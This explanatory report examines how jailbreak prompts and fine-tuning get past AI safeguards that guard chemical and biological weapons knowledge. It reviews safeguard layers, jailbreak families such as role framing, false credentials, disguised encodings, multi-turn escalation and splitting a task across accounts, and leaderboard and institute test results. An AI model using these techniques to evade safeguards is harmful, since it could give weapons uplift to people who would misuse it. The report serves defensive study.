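# Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning as routes to dangerous scientific knowledge in AI models

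## What is being protected, and what are the two routes around the protection?

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train them on very large collections of text, much of it scientific, including textbooks, journal articles, laboratory manuals and forum posts about failed experiments. The models can therefore answer many chemistry and biology questions as well as a specialist could. A small part of what they can answer is hazardous knowledge, meaning scientific information that would materially help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

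Developers try to keep dangerous scientific knowledge from people who would misuse it, but there are two main ways around their safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and can remove its tendency to refuse such requests.

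### Knowing something and declining to say it

A model can learn hazardous knowledge from ordinary scientific papers, even if its developer includes no material on weapons. Predicting the next word in a paper on how a virus enters a cell requires some information about viruses and cells, and training adjusts the model's weights until they hold it. Someone who develops vaccines and someone who wants to cause an outbreak need to understand much of the same biology. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of what models refuse in biology, starts from the problem that knowledge of virology and bioengineering has already sped up useful research but can also be misused.

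The knowledge also goes beyond the basics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked models and people with doctorates open-ended biology questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched the experts in 2024 and have since exceeded their score by up to 60%.

Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but it can leave the model's knowledge in place. Two sets of tests from late 2026 show this.

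The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers several variants of one OpenAI model. The variants were built on the same checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) but had different safeguards switched on. On a test of practical virology, four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered, compared with 21.6% for human experts. But on a benchmark of requests to defeat the screening of DNA orders, the variant without biological safeguards refused nothing, while the variants with full production safeguards refused everything.

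The other case is GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI added no training data or further fine-tuning, and changed only the limit on what the model answers and who may use it. On a set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%, with refusals not counted as right answers. These are OpenAI's own results, but the knowledge behind the extra fifteen points was probably already in the weights.

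### The layers of protection

Developers protect hazardous knowledge at several points between the collection of training data and the customer's account. The earliest protection is filtering the training data to try to keep the model from learning the material at all. OpenAI did this for two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company removed harmful content from the data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) and found that the resulting models scored low on a proxy for biological threat knowledge, with no loss of general ability.

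Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that work on proteins and genomes instead of ordinary language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, out of the training data. Deciding how much to filter is difficult because removing too much also removes useful science. The UK AI Security Institute considers it still unclear how targeted filtering can be in practice.

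Refusal training is the next layer. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it replies. Some developers have their models refuse broad categories of biology as a precaution, while others are more permissive and risk letting through the material that matters most. *BioTIER* treats this trade-off as the central difficulty of current safeguards. Refusal behaviour also does not carry over reliably from one version of a model to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the refusal boundaries of two new models after it saw "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

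A safeguard classifier is a separate model, or a probe of the main model's internal signals, that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. It does not rely on the main model to refuse. Its typical error is blocking harmless content. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce such errors. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so legitimate virologists are still blocked.

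Account monitoring tracks a customer's activity over time and often takes effect after the model has replied. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily. This layer therefore depends heavily on what a company looks for and how it responds. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspended accounts whose users had asked about poisons and biological weapons but did not report those users to the authorities, which the law does not require.

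The last protection is access rules, which determine who may use a model. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations that can show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use and control over who logs in. Qualified people must also review the model's results before these inform experiments or publications. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) uses the term "trust-based access" for this arrangement. Approved organisations get a model that refuses less, so protection depends more on the vetting.

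OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues for many layers of protection because any one of them may fail, though it mostly discusses models that misbehave on their own account. SecureBio found one layer failing in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. With the classifiers switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening benchmark, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Testing only the complete product would have missed this, because the classifiers blocked every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request without the classifiers. SecureBio notes that the model's own refusals matter because a jailbreak may get past a classifier and a developer may turn classifiers off for trusted customers.

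### The two routes

A jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged. The attacker uses the model through a service, where the developer holds the weights, runs the classifiers and can log what passes through. The prompt has to get past both the model's trained refusals and the classifiers, preferably without drawing attention to the account. A successful jailbreak works until the developer notices and fixes the weakness. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than a phrasing that happens to work once, and much more important for the developer to find first.

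Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model on their own or rented computers, where the developer cannot see what they do. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove such models' refusals, that users can disable any added classifiers, and that the developer cannot patch weaknesses after release. When OpenAI released its own open weights, it also acknowledged that it could not add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

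Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model, and the customer uses that copy without receiving its weights. This is an intermediate case because the copy may refuse less than the original, but it still runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can inspect the uploaded examples and the later requests.

The table sets out which layers remain on each path.

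| Layer | Prompt to a hosted model | Fine-tuning through a developer's service | Fine-tuning an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Remains | Remains, though new training may add knowledge | Remains, though new training may add knowledge |
| Refusal training | Under attack | Under attack | Under attack, and beyond repair by the developer |
| Safeguard classifiers | Remain, also under attack | Remain if the developer applies them to private copies | Absent, unless whoever runs the model adds them |
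| Account monitoring | Remains | Remains, and can cover the uploaded examples | Absent |
| Access rules | Remain | Remain | Absent after the download |

Only the layer that acts on the knowledge itself survives in the last column, though perhaps not intact. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found data filtering in open-weight protein models effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

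The two routes can also be combined. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes someone collecting a guarded model's answers without permission and training a second model on them. The second model can gain some of the first one's abilities without any of its safeguards. Even the skills it learns from harmless answers may serve harmful ends.

### Three questions that public debate runs together

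In July 2026 The Decoder, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that some ChatGPT users had received step-by-step guides to making poisons or biological weapons, which OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The report establishes that the model answered, but not whether the guides were correct. The Decoder also leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find.

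The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it gets a model to answer, as judged by a stated grader. Graders vary in strictness, and many check only whether the model complied. The UK AI Security Institute warns that compliance "may not be indicative of risk", because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

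Refusals make it hard to measure what a model knows, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have answered correctly. Testers can adjust their scores to account for this. SecureBio excludes refused questions. OpenAI calculates an additional, more cautious score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises GPT-Rosalind-6 from 78.3% to 85.0%. Laboratories can measure full capability more directly with a helpful-only model, a version without refusals that they keep inside the company. OpenAI made one from its larger open-weight model before release, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker might get out of the released model.

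In tests on influence campaigns, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, while the fully trained model refused the tasks. The refusals alone would not have revealed this limit, because a model able to do the work could have refused in the same way. A helpful-only score still doesn't measure how well a person could act on the model's answers.

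Uplift is how much better someone does a task with the model than with other resources, usually the internet. It depends on who is asking. Anthropic judges that its Sonnet 5 model gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons, and is uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

**Example – A high score with little effect (invented figures)**

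A tester sends a model 100 harmful requests with a jailbreak attached, and the model answers 90 of them. A specialist finds 54 of the answers correct and complete enough to use. An hour with a search engine would have turned up everything in 48 of those 54, so only six contain usable information that is harder to find.

A second team then recruits 200 novices for a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Half are allowed to use only the internet, and the other half can also use the model with its refusals removed. Five people in the first group and six in the second finish the task.

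The attack success rate is 90%, 60% of answers are correct, and the uplift is one percentage point. Most participants failed because of problems that text did not fix, such as poor bench technique.

Different invented figures would give a different result. If one of the six new answers removed the obstacle that stopped nearly everybody, thirty people in the second group might finish, with the attack success rate still at 90%. Even one more success in a hundred matters when success means a weapon. The example shows only that the first number cannot be used in place of the third.

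*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the organisation Active Site, describes a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI models. Only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, and success was low in both groups of roughly 76 people. Someone with about an even chance at each of several tasks will seldom complete them all, and when so few people finish, one or two lucky participants can change the result of the comparison. Wrong answers from the models also seem to have contributed. SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, later examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute says that in its internal studies novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory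 tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

### Why chemistry and biology come first

In the worst case, a small group could release a pathogen that spreads from person to person, far beyond where it was released, and do harm on a scale that used to require a state. The AI tools that could help such a group may also speed up the search for new treatments, as the biologist Steph Guerra explains in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), so withholding biological knowledge from everyone could delay those treatments.

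There is also a more practical reason. The UK AI Security Institute, which lists biological misuse among the most heavily defended domains, suggests that a category of misuse with few benign applications is easier to guard against without blocking useful work. This is true of weapon-making itself, but much less so of the related virology and toxicology, as Anthropic's false alarms show.

Biology may no longer be the top concern, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra places the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on the company's scale of dangerous capabilities, and announces significantly stronger cybersecurity protections. The company rates GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights, one level lower for biology and chemistry.

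## Why can a prompt get past a model's refusals?

A model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer. Refusal training makes a refusal the likely reply to a harmful request, but does not add a separate rule that overrides everything else in the prompt. The model uses the same weights to refuse, follow instructions and continue stories, so a change in the prompt's wording can lead it to answer instead of refusing.

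### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still start from, then tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time. Both explanations attribute jailbreaks to how developers train models.

One reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a developer trains a book club assistant to answer every question fully but never give away an ending. If a member asks for a complete summary of a novel, the assistant cannot meet both goals, so its reply depends on how strongly training reinforced each one and on how the member words the request. Jailbreaks of this type word a harmful request so that the model's training to help outweighs its training to refuse.

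Safety training always involves a trade-off with what the model learned before, because the conflict is built into the training method. Wei and colleagues point to the method behind GPT-4, which rewards a model for approved answers but also penalises it for moving too far from the original text-predicting model.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. Suppose all the book club's training examples about endings concerned novels and films, and a member asks about a ballet. The assistant knows the plot from its original training and gives the ending away, because it never learned to withhold the endings of ballets. Gaps like this are hard to avoid because the original training data is much larger and more varied than the safety data.

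Wei and colleagues could test these explanations only from the outside, because the companies kept the details of their models private. They wrote attacks that should work if the explanations were right, then changed the element that was supposed to matter. On GPT-4, the altered versions of two attacks based on conflicting goals succeeded much less often or not at all. This is good evidence that the explanations are at least partly right, but not that they are complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on both explanations but still calls them a hypothesis, and says the specific reasons for many failures are poorly understood. Kumari's newspaper guide, *Explained*, also describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between following instructions and refusing harmful ones.

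Wei and colleagues also argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. GPT-4 could understand some unusual inputs that its smaller predecessor could not, and it sometimes answered harmful requests written that way. Later evidence also indicates that capability alone gives little protection. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that scores on capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the larger improvements to targeted work by developers, such as adding classifiers.

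### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can also register that a request is harmful and still answer it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three small open-weight models had separate patterns of activity for whether a request was harmful and whether the model would refuse it.

To check that the patterns had different effects, the researchers gave the models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each request could cause harm. A model would normally answer no. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern tended to change the answer to yes, while strengthening the refusal pattern left it at no.

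Some of the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues studied weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern largely in place. A detector they built on the harmfulness pattern performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to screen for harmful content. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five families of models and proposed training that links the two patterns, so that a model refuses when it recognises harm.

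*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses a related idea in a system designed for commercial use. Its probes read internal signals that the main model computes anyway, so they add very little computation. They also seem to detect things that separate classifiers miss.

### The main families of jailbreak

Fictional or role framing presents a harmful request as part of a story or as something a character would say. When this works, it shows that a model's refusals can depend too much on how a request looks and too little on what the answer would contain. Developers can train against a framing they know about, but the fix may be narrow. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, yet it also refused a harmless request framed in the same way and remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. A classifier that checks the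 answer is a more general defence, because working instructions are equally dangerous whether or not they appear in a story.

False authority means claiming a job, an employer or a purpose that would make the request legitimate. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats claims of an educational or research purpose as a case of competing objectives. Models are vulnerable to such claims because they cannot check who is typing, so the best remedy is access rules that verify users beforehand.

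Even verified credentials may not show that a request is safe. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a grant application, blocked by a classifier, that presented the researchers as civilians although the project had ties to a military research institute. But the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, and according to CBS News the company could not "assert that they intended harm". Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* quotes Anthropic's warning that beneficial uses of biology can provide "plausible deniability" for harmful research. Vetting therefore has to cover the purpose of the work as well as the person's job.

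A prompt can disguise the request or the reply by putting it in a form that the model can process but its safeguards may not recognise. This failure, called mismatched generalisation, can affect classifiers as well as refusal training. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a simpler filter will miss text that the model can process.

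The classifier also needs enough context. Anthropic's first system screened requests and replies separately. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that this system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it could miss a reply whose meaning was clear only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads both together, and had people try to break each system. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, though two weaknesses are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the company added a cheaper one that screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the more expensive one.

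Gradual escalation starts with ordinary questions and moves towards a harmful one over several turns. It defeats safeguards that check each message separately, so the solution is a classifier that checks the whole conversation. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that none of the major chatbots that the technology company Cisco tested fully resisted attempts of up to five turns.

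A user can split a task into several innocent-looking questions and combine the answers elsewhere. Refusal training is a poor defence against this because no single question deserves a refusal. Account monitoring can help instead, but only if the developer can connect the questions.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs a list of known jailbreaks against a model and counts how many work. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies how the model responds and adjusts the attack, as real attackers who care about the result will do.

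Fixed test lists usually contain jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. Developers can train a new model to refuse those prompts, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the model has learned the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

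The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf. On one small model, the average success rate of the best attack on each defence rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The fixed tests used 420 cases, but the adaptive tests used only 40 of them, all already known to be vulnerable, which may account for part of the difference.

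Someone without much skill can get past a model's refusals by trying many times. Suppose a defence stops 99 of every 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same failed prompt may achieve nothing, but someone who learns from each failure can have a better chance than the one calculated here.

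*SoK* (2026), a review of research on jailbreaks, found that 20 of 28 earlier studies evaluated attacks only by their success rate, which does not capture how attackers adapt.

Defences also become less effective as jailbreaks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used ten months of real conversations to show that a detector trained only once eventually fails. Retraining it every week reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests. This worked because widely used jailbreaks changed slowly. A skilled attacker targeting one system may change methods much faster.

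An attacker who adapts usually needs many attempts, which leave evidence that the developer can detect. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across their traffic instead of judging each interaction on its own. If the developer closes accounts that show such patterns, each failed attempt also adds to the risk that the attacker will lose the account.

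### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose a family is planning a surprise party for Anna. She asks one relative whether he is free on Saturday, another which cake he likes, and a third how to get to the village hall. No single answer gives away the secret, but Anna can work it out from all three. A relative who heard all three questions might have noticed what she was doing.

A classifier that screens messages one at a time can miss a harmful task split across several requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well detectors could tell pieces of harmful biology and cybersecurity tasks from pieces of acceptable ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a standard safeguard model scored 0.60 on the split-up requests and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. After extra training on examples of the same attacks,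 its scores rose to 0.76 and 0.89.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that keeps a user's most suspicious messages and judges them together, which raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. A determined attacker could still evade it, and it depends on messages being linked to the person who sent them.

That is a serious limitation, because one person can use several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts belonging to one person, who combines the answers, with three accounts belonging to strangers. If the messages, their timing and all the account details are identical in both cases, the developer cannot tell them apart. A better classifier would not help, because the data available to the developer does not show who receives the answers.

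Sun and colleagues show that a defence can still work if the ordinary users who ask similar questions keep the same accounts, because a new account is then a warning sign. But if many ordinary users also arrive on new accounts, blocking the attacker means blocking them too. Even when ordinary users keep their accounts, the defence fails if an attacker can keep trying and learn from what the system blocks.

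They then tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, together with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of information or functionality. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. A computer could check these tasks automatically, so the result may not fully apply to laboratory work, where someone still has to combine the answers correctly and do the work by hand.

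Anthropic's investigations show that account monitoring is useful but limited. Business Standard describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning potentially dangerous virus research. Classifiers had kept the researcher from using the company's more capable models, and the long message history helped show what the work was for. In the grant application case, however, the operator used new identities to regain access after Anthropic banned the original accounts.

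Sun and colleagues suggest reliably linking accounts to people, imposing a cost for creating new identities, or controlling how customers use the answers. Stronger identity checks would make it harder to spread a task over many accounts, but they would also reduce privacy and could shut out legitimate users.

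## How well do current frontier models hold up, and what do the success rates mean?

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on each of two leading models and none on two others. The researchers ran the test for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and used the same requests and grader for every model. Most published success rates come from tests that differ in their attacks, requests or grader, so a model with a 10% success rate for attacks in one test may be no safer than a model with a 50% rate in another.

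### The same attacks on four models

Timm and colleagues started from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. Some attacks included a scripted second message, but none changed in response to the model's answers.

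The researchers attached the attacks to 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cybersecurity. In each domain, half were technical requests that would be hard to pass off as ordinary research, and outside specialists reviewed them. The other half stated a harmful aim. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got at least 75% of a domain's requests answered.

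The researchers tested the attacks in stages because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it for that domain if it worked on fewer than four. The remaining attacks had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests, and then on at least 75% of the full set.

The specialists disagreed most about the chemistry and explosives requests, some of which might have legitimate uses. But the models refused almost all of these too without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks were probably why they answered.

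| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, also known as xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 if one exists |

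The counts include every attack that was universal in at least one domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had none.

Differences in settings do not explain the gap. More reasoning before an answer generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The researchers ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning level, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level, which should have made those two easier to jailbreak.

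Expert guidance made a large difference on the two weaker models. About three quarters of the expert-guided attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with about one in sixteen of the random ones. However, the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the success rates of the two searches were strongly correlated (0.93). A developer could therefore use an inexpensive automated search to decide where experts should focus.

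A developer can also improve a model's defenses in one domain without improving them in others. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they produced a similar number or more on the newer model.

FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the results of two searches together and reports 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The detailed results do not support calling them distinct. Timm and colleagues point out that many successful attacks may be small variations on one idea, and that a raw count does not separate these from attacks that exploit different weaknesses.

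### How much a zero rules out

The random attacks are a sample from more than 100 million possible combinations, so each count has a margin of error. Grok 4.5 had 63 successes in 1,000, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 8% for the share of all combinations that would be universal on it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the interval is about 1% to 3%. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

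Finding no successes in 1,000 attempts does not rule out a low success rate. If three in every thousand combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Timm and colleagues estimate the range of plausible rates with a standard method called the Wilson interval. For zero successes in n attempts, its upper limit at 95% confidence is 3.84 / (n + 3.84), or about 0.4% for 1,000 attempts.

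If 0.4% of a pool of 100 million combinations worked, that would be 400,000 jailbreaks. The true number for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol may well be zero, but a sample this size cannot establish that. The interval applies only to combinations of the 67 building blocks, and a different kind of attack could have a much higher success rate.

Grading errors also make the success rates less certain, especially in biology. An automated grader scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and counted it as a jailbreak only if it passed all three checks. FAR.AI's own testers then labelled 600 answers by hand. Compared with their labels, the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones. In biology it missed a third of the real ones (20 of 60).

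Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed elsewhere. But if the grader missed a third of successful biology answers evenly, even a jailbreak that got every request answered would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors cannot be quite that even, since the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, finding none in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed about 11% of successful answers.

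The biology result also contradicts part of FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes $58 as enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The $58 is an average over jailbreaks that each worked in at least one domain, and none of the jailbreaks from the random search was universal in biology.

### What the dollar figures measure

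FAR.AI calculated the $58 by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the cost per jailbreak by the number found gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are modest sums for a company testing its own model.

An average of this kind can make a model look easier to break than it is, because finding 20 variations of one jailbreak lowers the average without revealing 20 separate weaknesses. An attacker may also need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for someone who tests attacks one at a time, checks the promising ones carefully and stops at the first that proves universal. This estimate also gives less weight to attacks that closely resemble each other.

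On this measure, one universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither range includes biology, where there was no universal jailbreak to price. If the attacker skips the quick first check and tests every candidate in full, the cost rises to $719 to $954 on Grok 4.5 and about $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The models rank in the same order under both methods, but the domains do not. In the announcement, cybersecurity is Grok 4.5's weakest domain, at $24, but in the second estimate it is the most expensive of the four domains in which that model failed. A regulator could use these figures to compare models, but should not rely on them to decide which domain most needs attention.

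The $14,200 figure for the two stronger models is a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers found none, so they had no success rate to calculate from and used a standard rule instead. If a search of this size found three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, so a higher success rate than that is unlikely. At that rate, finding one would cost $14,200, and at any lower rate it would cost more.

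The limit therefore depends on how much FAR.AI tested. A larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher limit for the same models. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same $14,200 limit for biology, but they may not be equally well protected.

These figures count only the cost of using the models, for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building the toolkit and the risk of losing the account. The first stage of the random search alone required 40,000 prompts per model, which would give a developer many opportunities to notice, though the test did not measure whether a developer would. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without the toolkit, the costs show only which models are harder to break.

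### A minimum standard

FAR.AI has proposed turning the test into a requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks can reliably get working instructions for mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Meeting the standard requires no new research, because the defences it relies on are publicly described and several developers already use them. These defences include separate filters on requests and answers, probes of the model's internal signals, and monitoring of its reasoning.

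A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to attacks that its competitors can already stop. Passing models may still be vulnerable to other attacks, because the first version of the standard leaves out every attack that adapts to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but they left them out because repeating an adaptive search across thousands of attacks and hundreds of requests would have been too expensive.

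The case for a common standard is that an attacker refused by Claude Fable 5 can try another model. Strong safeguards at two companies do little to stop someone who can get equally good answers from a third. How much this matters depends on whether the model with weaker safeguards can answer as well, which refusal tests don't measure.

### How long experts need

The time experts need to jailbreak a model is a better measure of what a determined attacker might achieve. The UK AI Security Institute asks its specialists to find a universal jailbreak and records how long they take. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they had tested.

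The time needed to jailbreak a model has risen sharply in some cases. The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first that worked on requests about biological misuse. The second required a new jailbreak and took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

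The institute compared only two systems, which it does not name, so the increase does not measure the industry's rate of progress. If different companies made the two systems, some of the increase may reflect differences between the companies. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks could defeat some recent systems.

Protection was usually weaker outside biology, even within a single model. In his talk, Davies says the safeguards took five hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some classifiers cover only one subject. Coverage was also uneven within subjects, and some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

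The institute's results are consistent with FAR.AI's zero success rates. The institute's experts can study a system for hours and invent new attacks, while FAR.AI used a set of attacks chosen before the test began. A model could resist all 1,500 of them and still fail after a day of expert work. The institute's published results also cover systems released up to October 2025, while FAR.AI tested newer models. Neither result shows how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

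### How developers train and test classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI, which developed the two models that held up, have both used layered defences since 2025. Anthropic added its classifiers to Claude Opus 4 that May, and OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent that July. Timm and colleagues credit the results to more than a year of testing and improvement. Four companies are too few to prove this explanation, but it is consistent with the UK institute's finding that effort matters more than a model's general ability.

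To train its classifier, Anthropic starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and answers of both kinds. It also rewrites them in other languages and styles, including those of known jailbreaks. The classifier learns from these examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful. If a new kind of misuse appears, the company can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

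The developer then chooses how suspicious a text must be before the classifier blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A block rate therefore means little without the rate of false refusals, because a developer could raise the block rate by lowering the threshold.

Anthropic tests its classifiers automatically against a fixed collection of jailbreaks, and people also spend thousands of hours trying to find new ones. It also measures false refusals on ordinary customer traffic and records how much extra computing the classifiers need.

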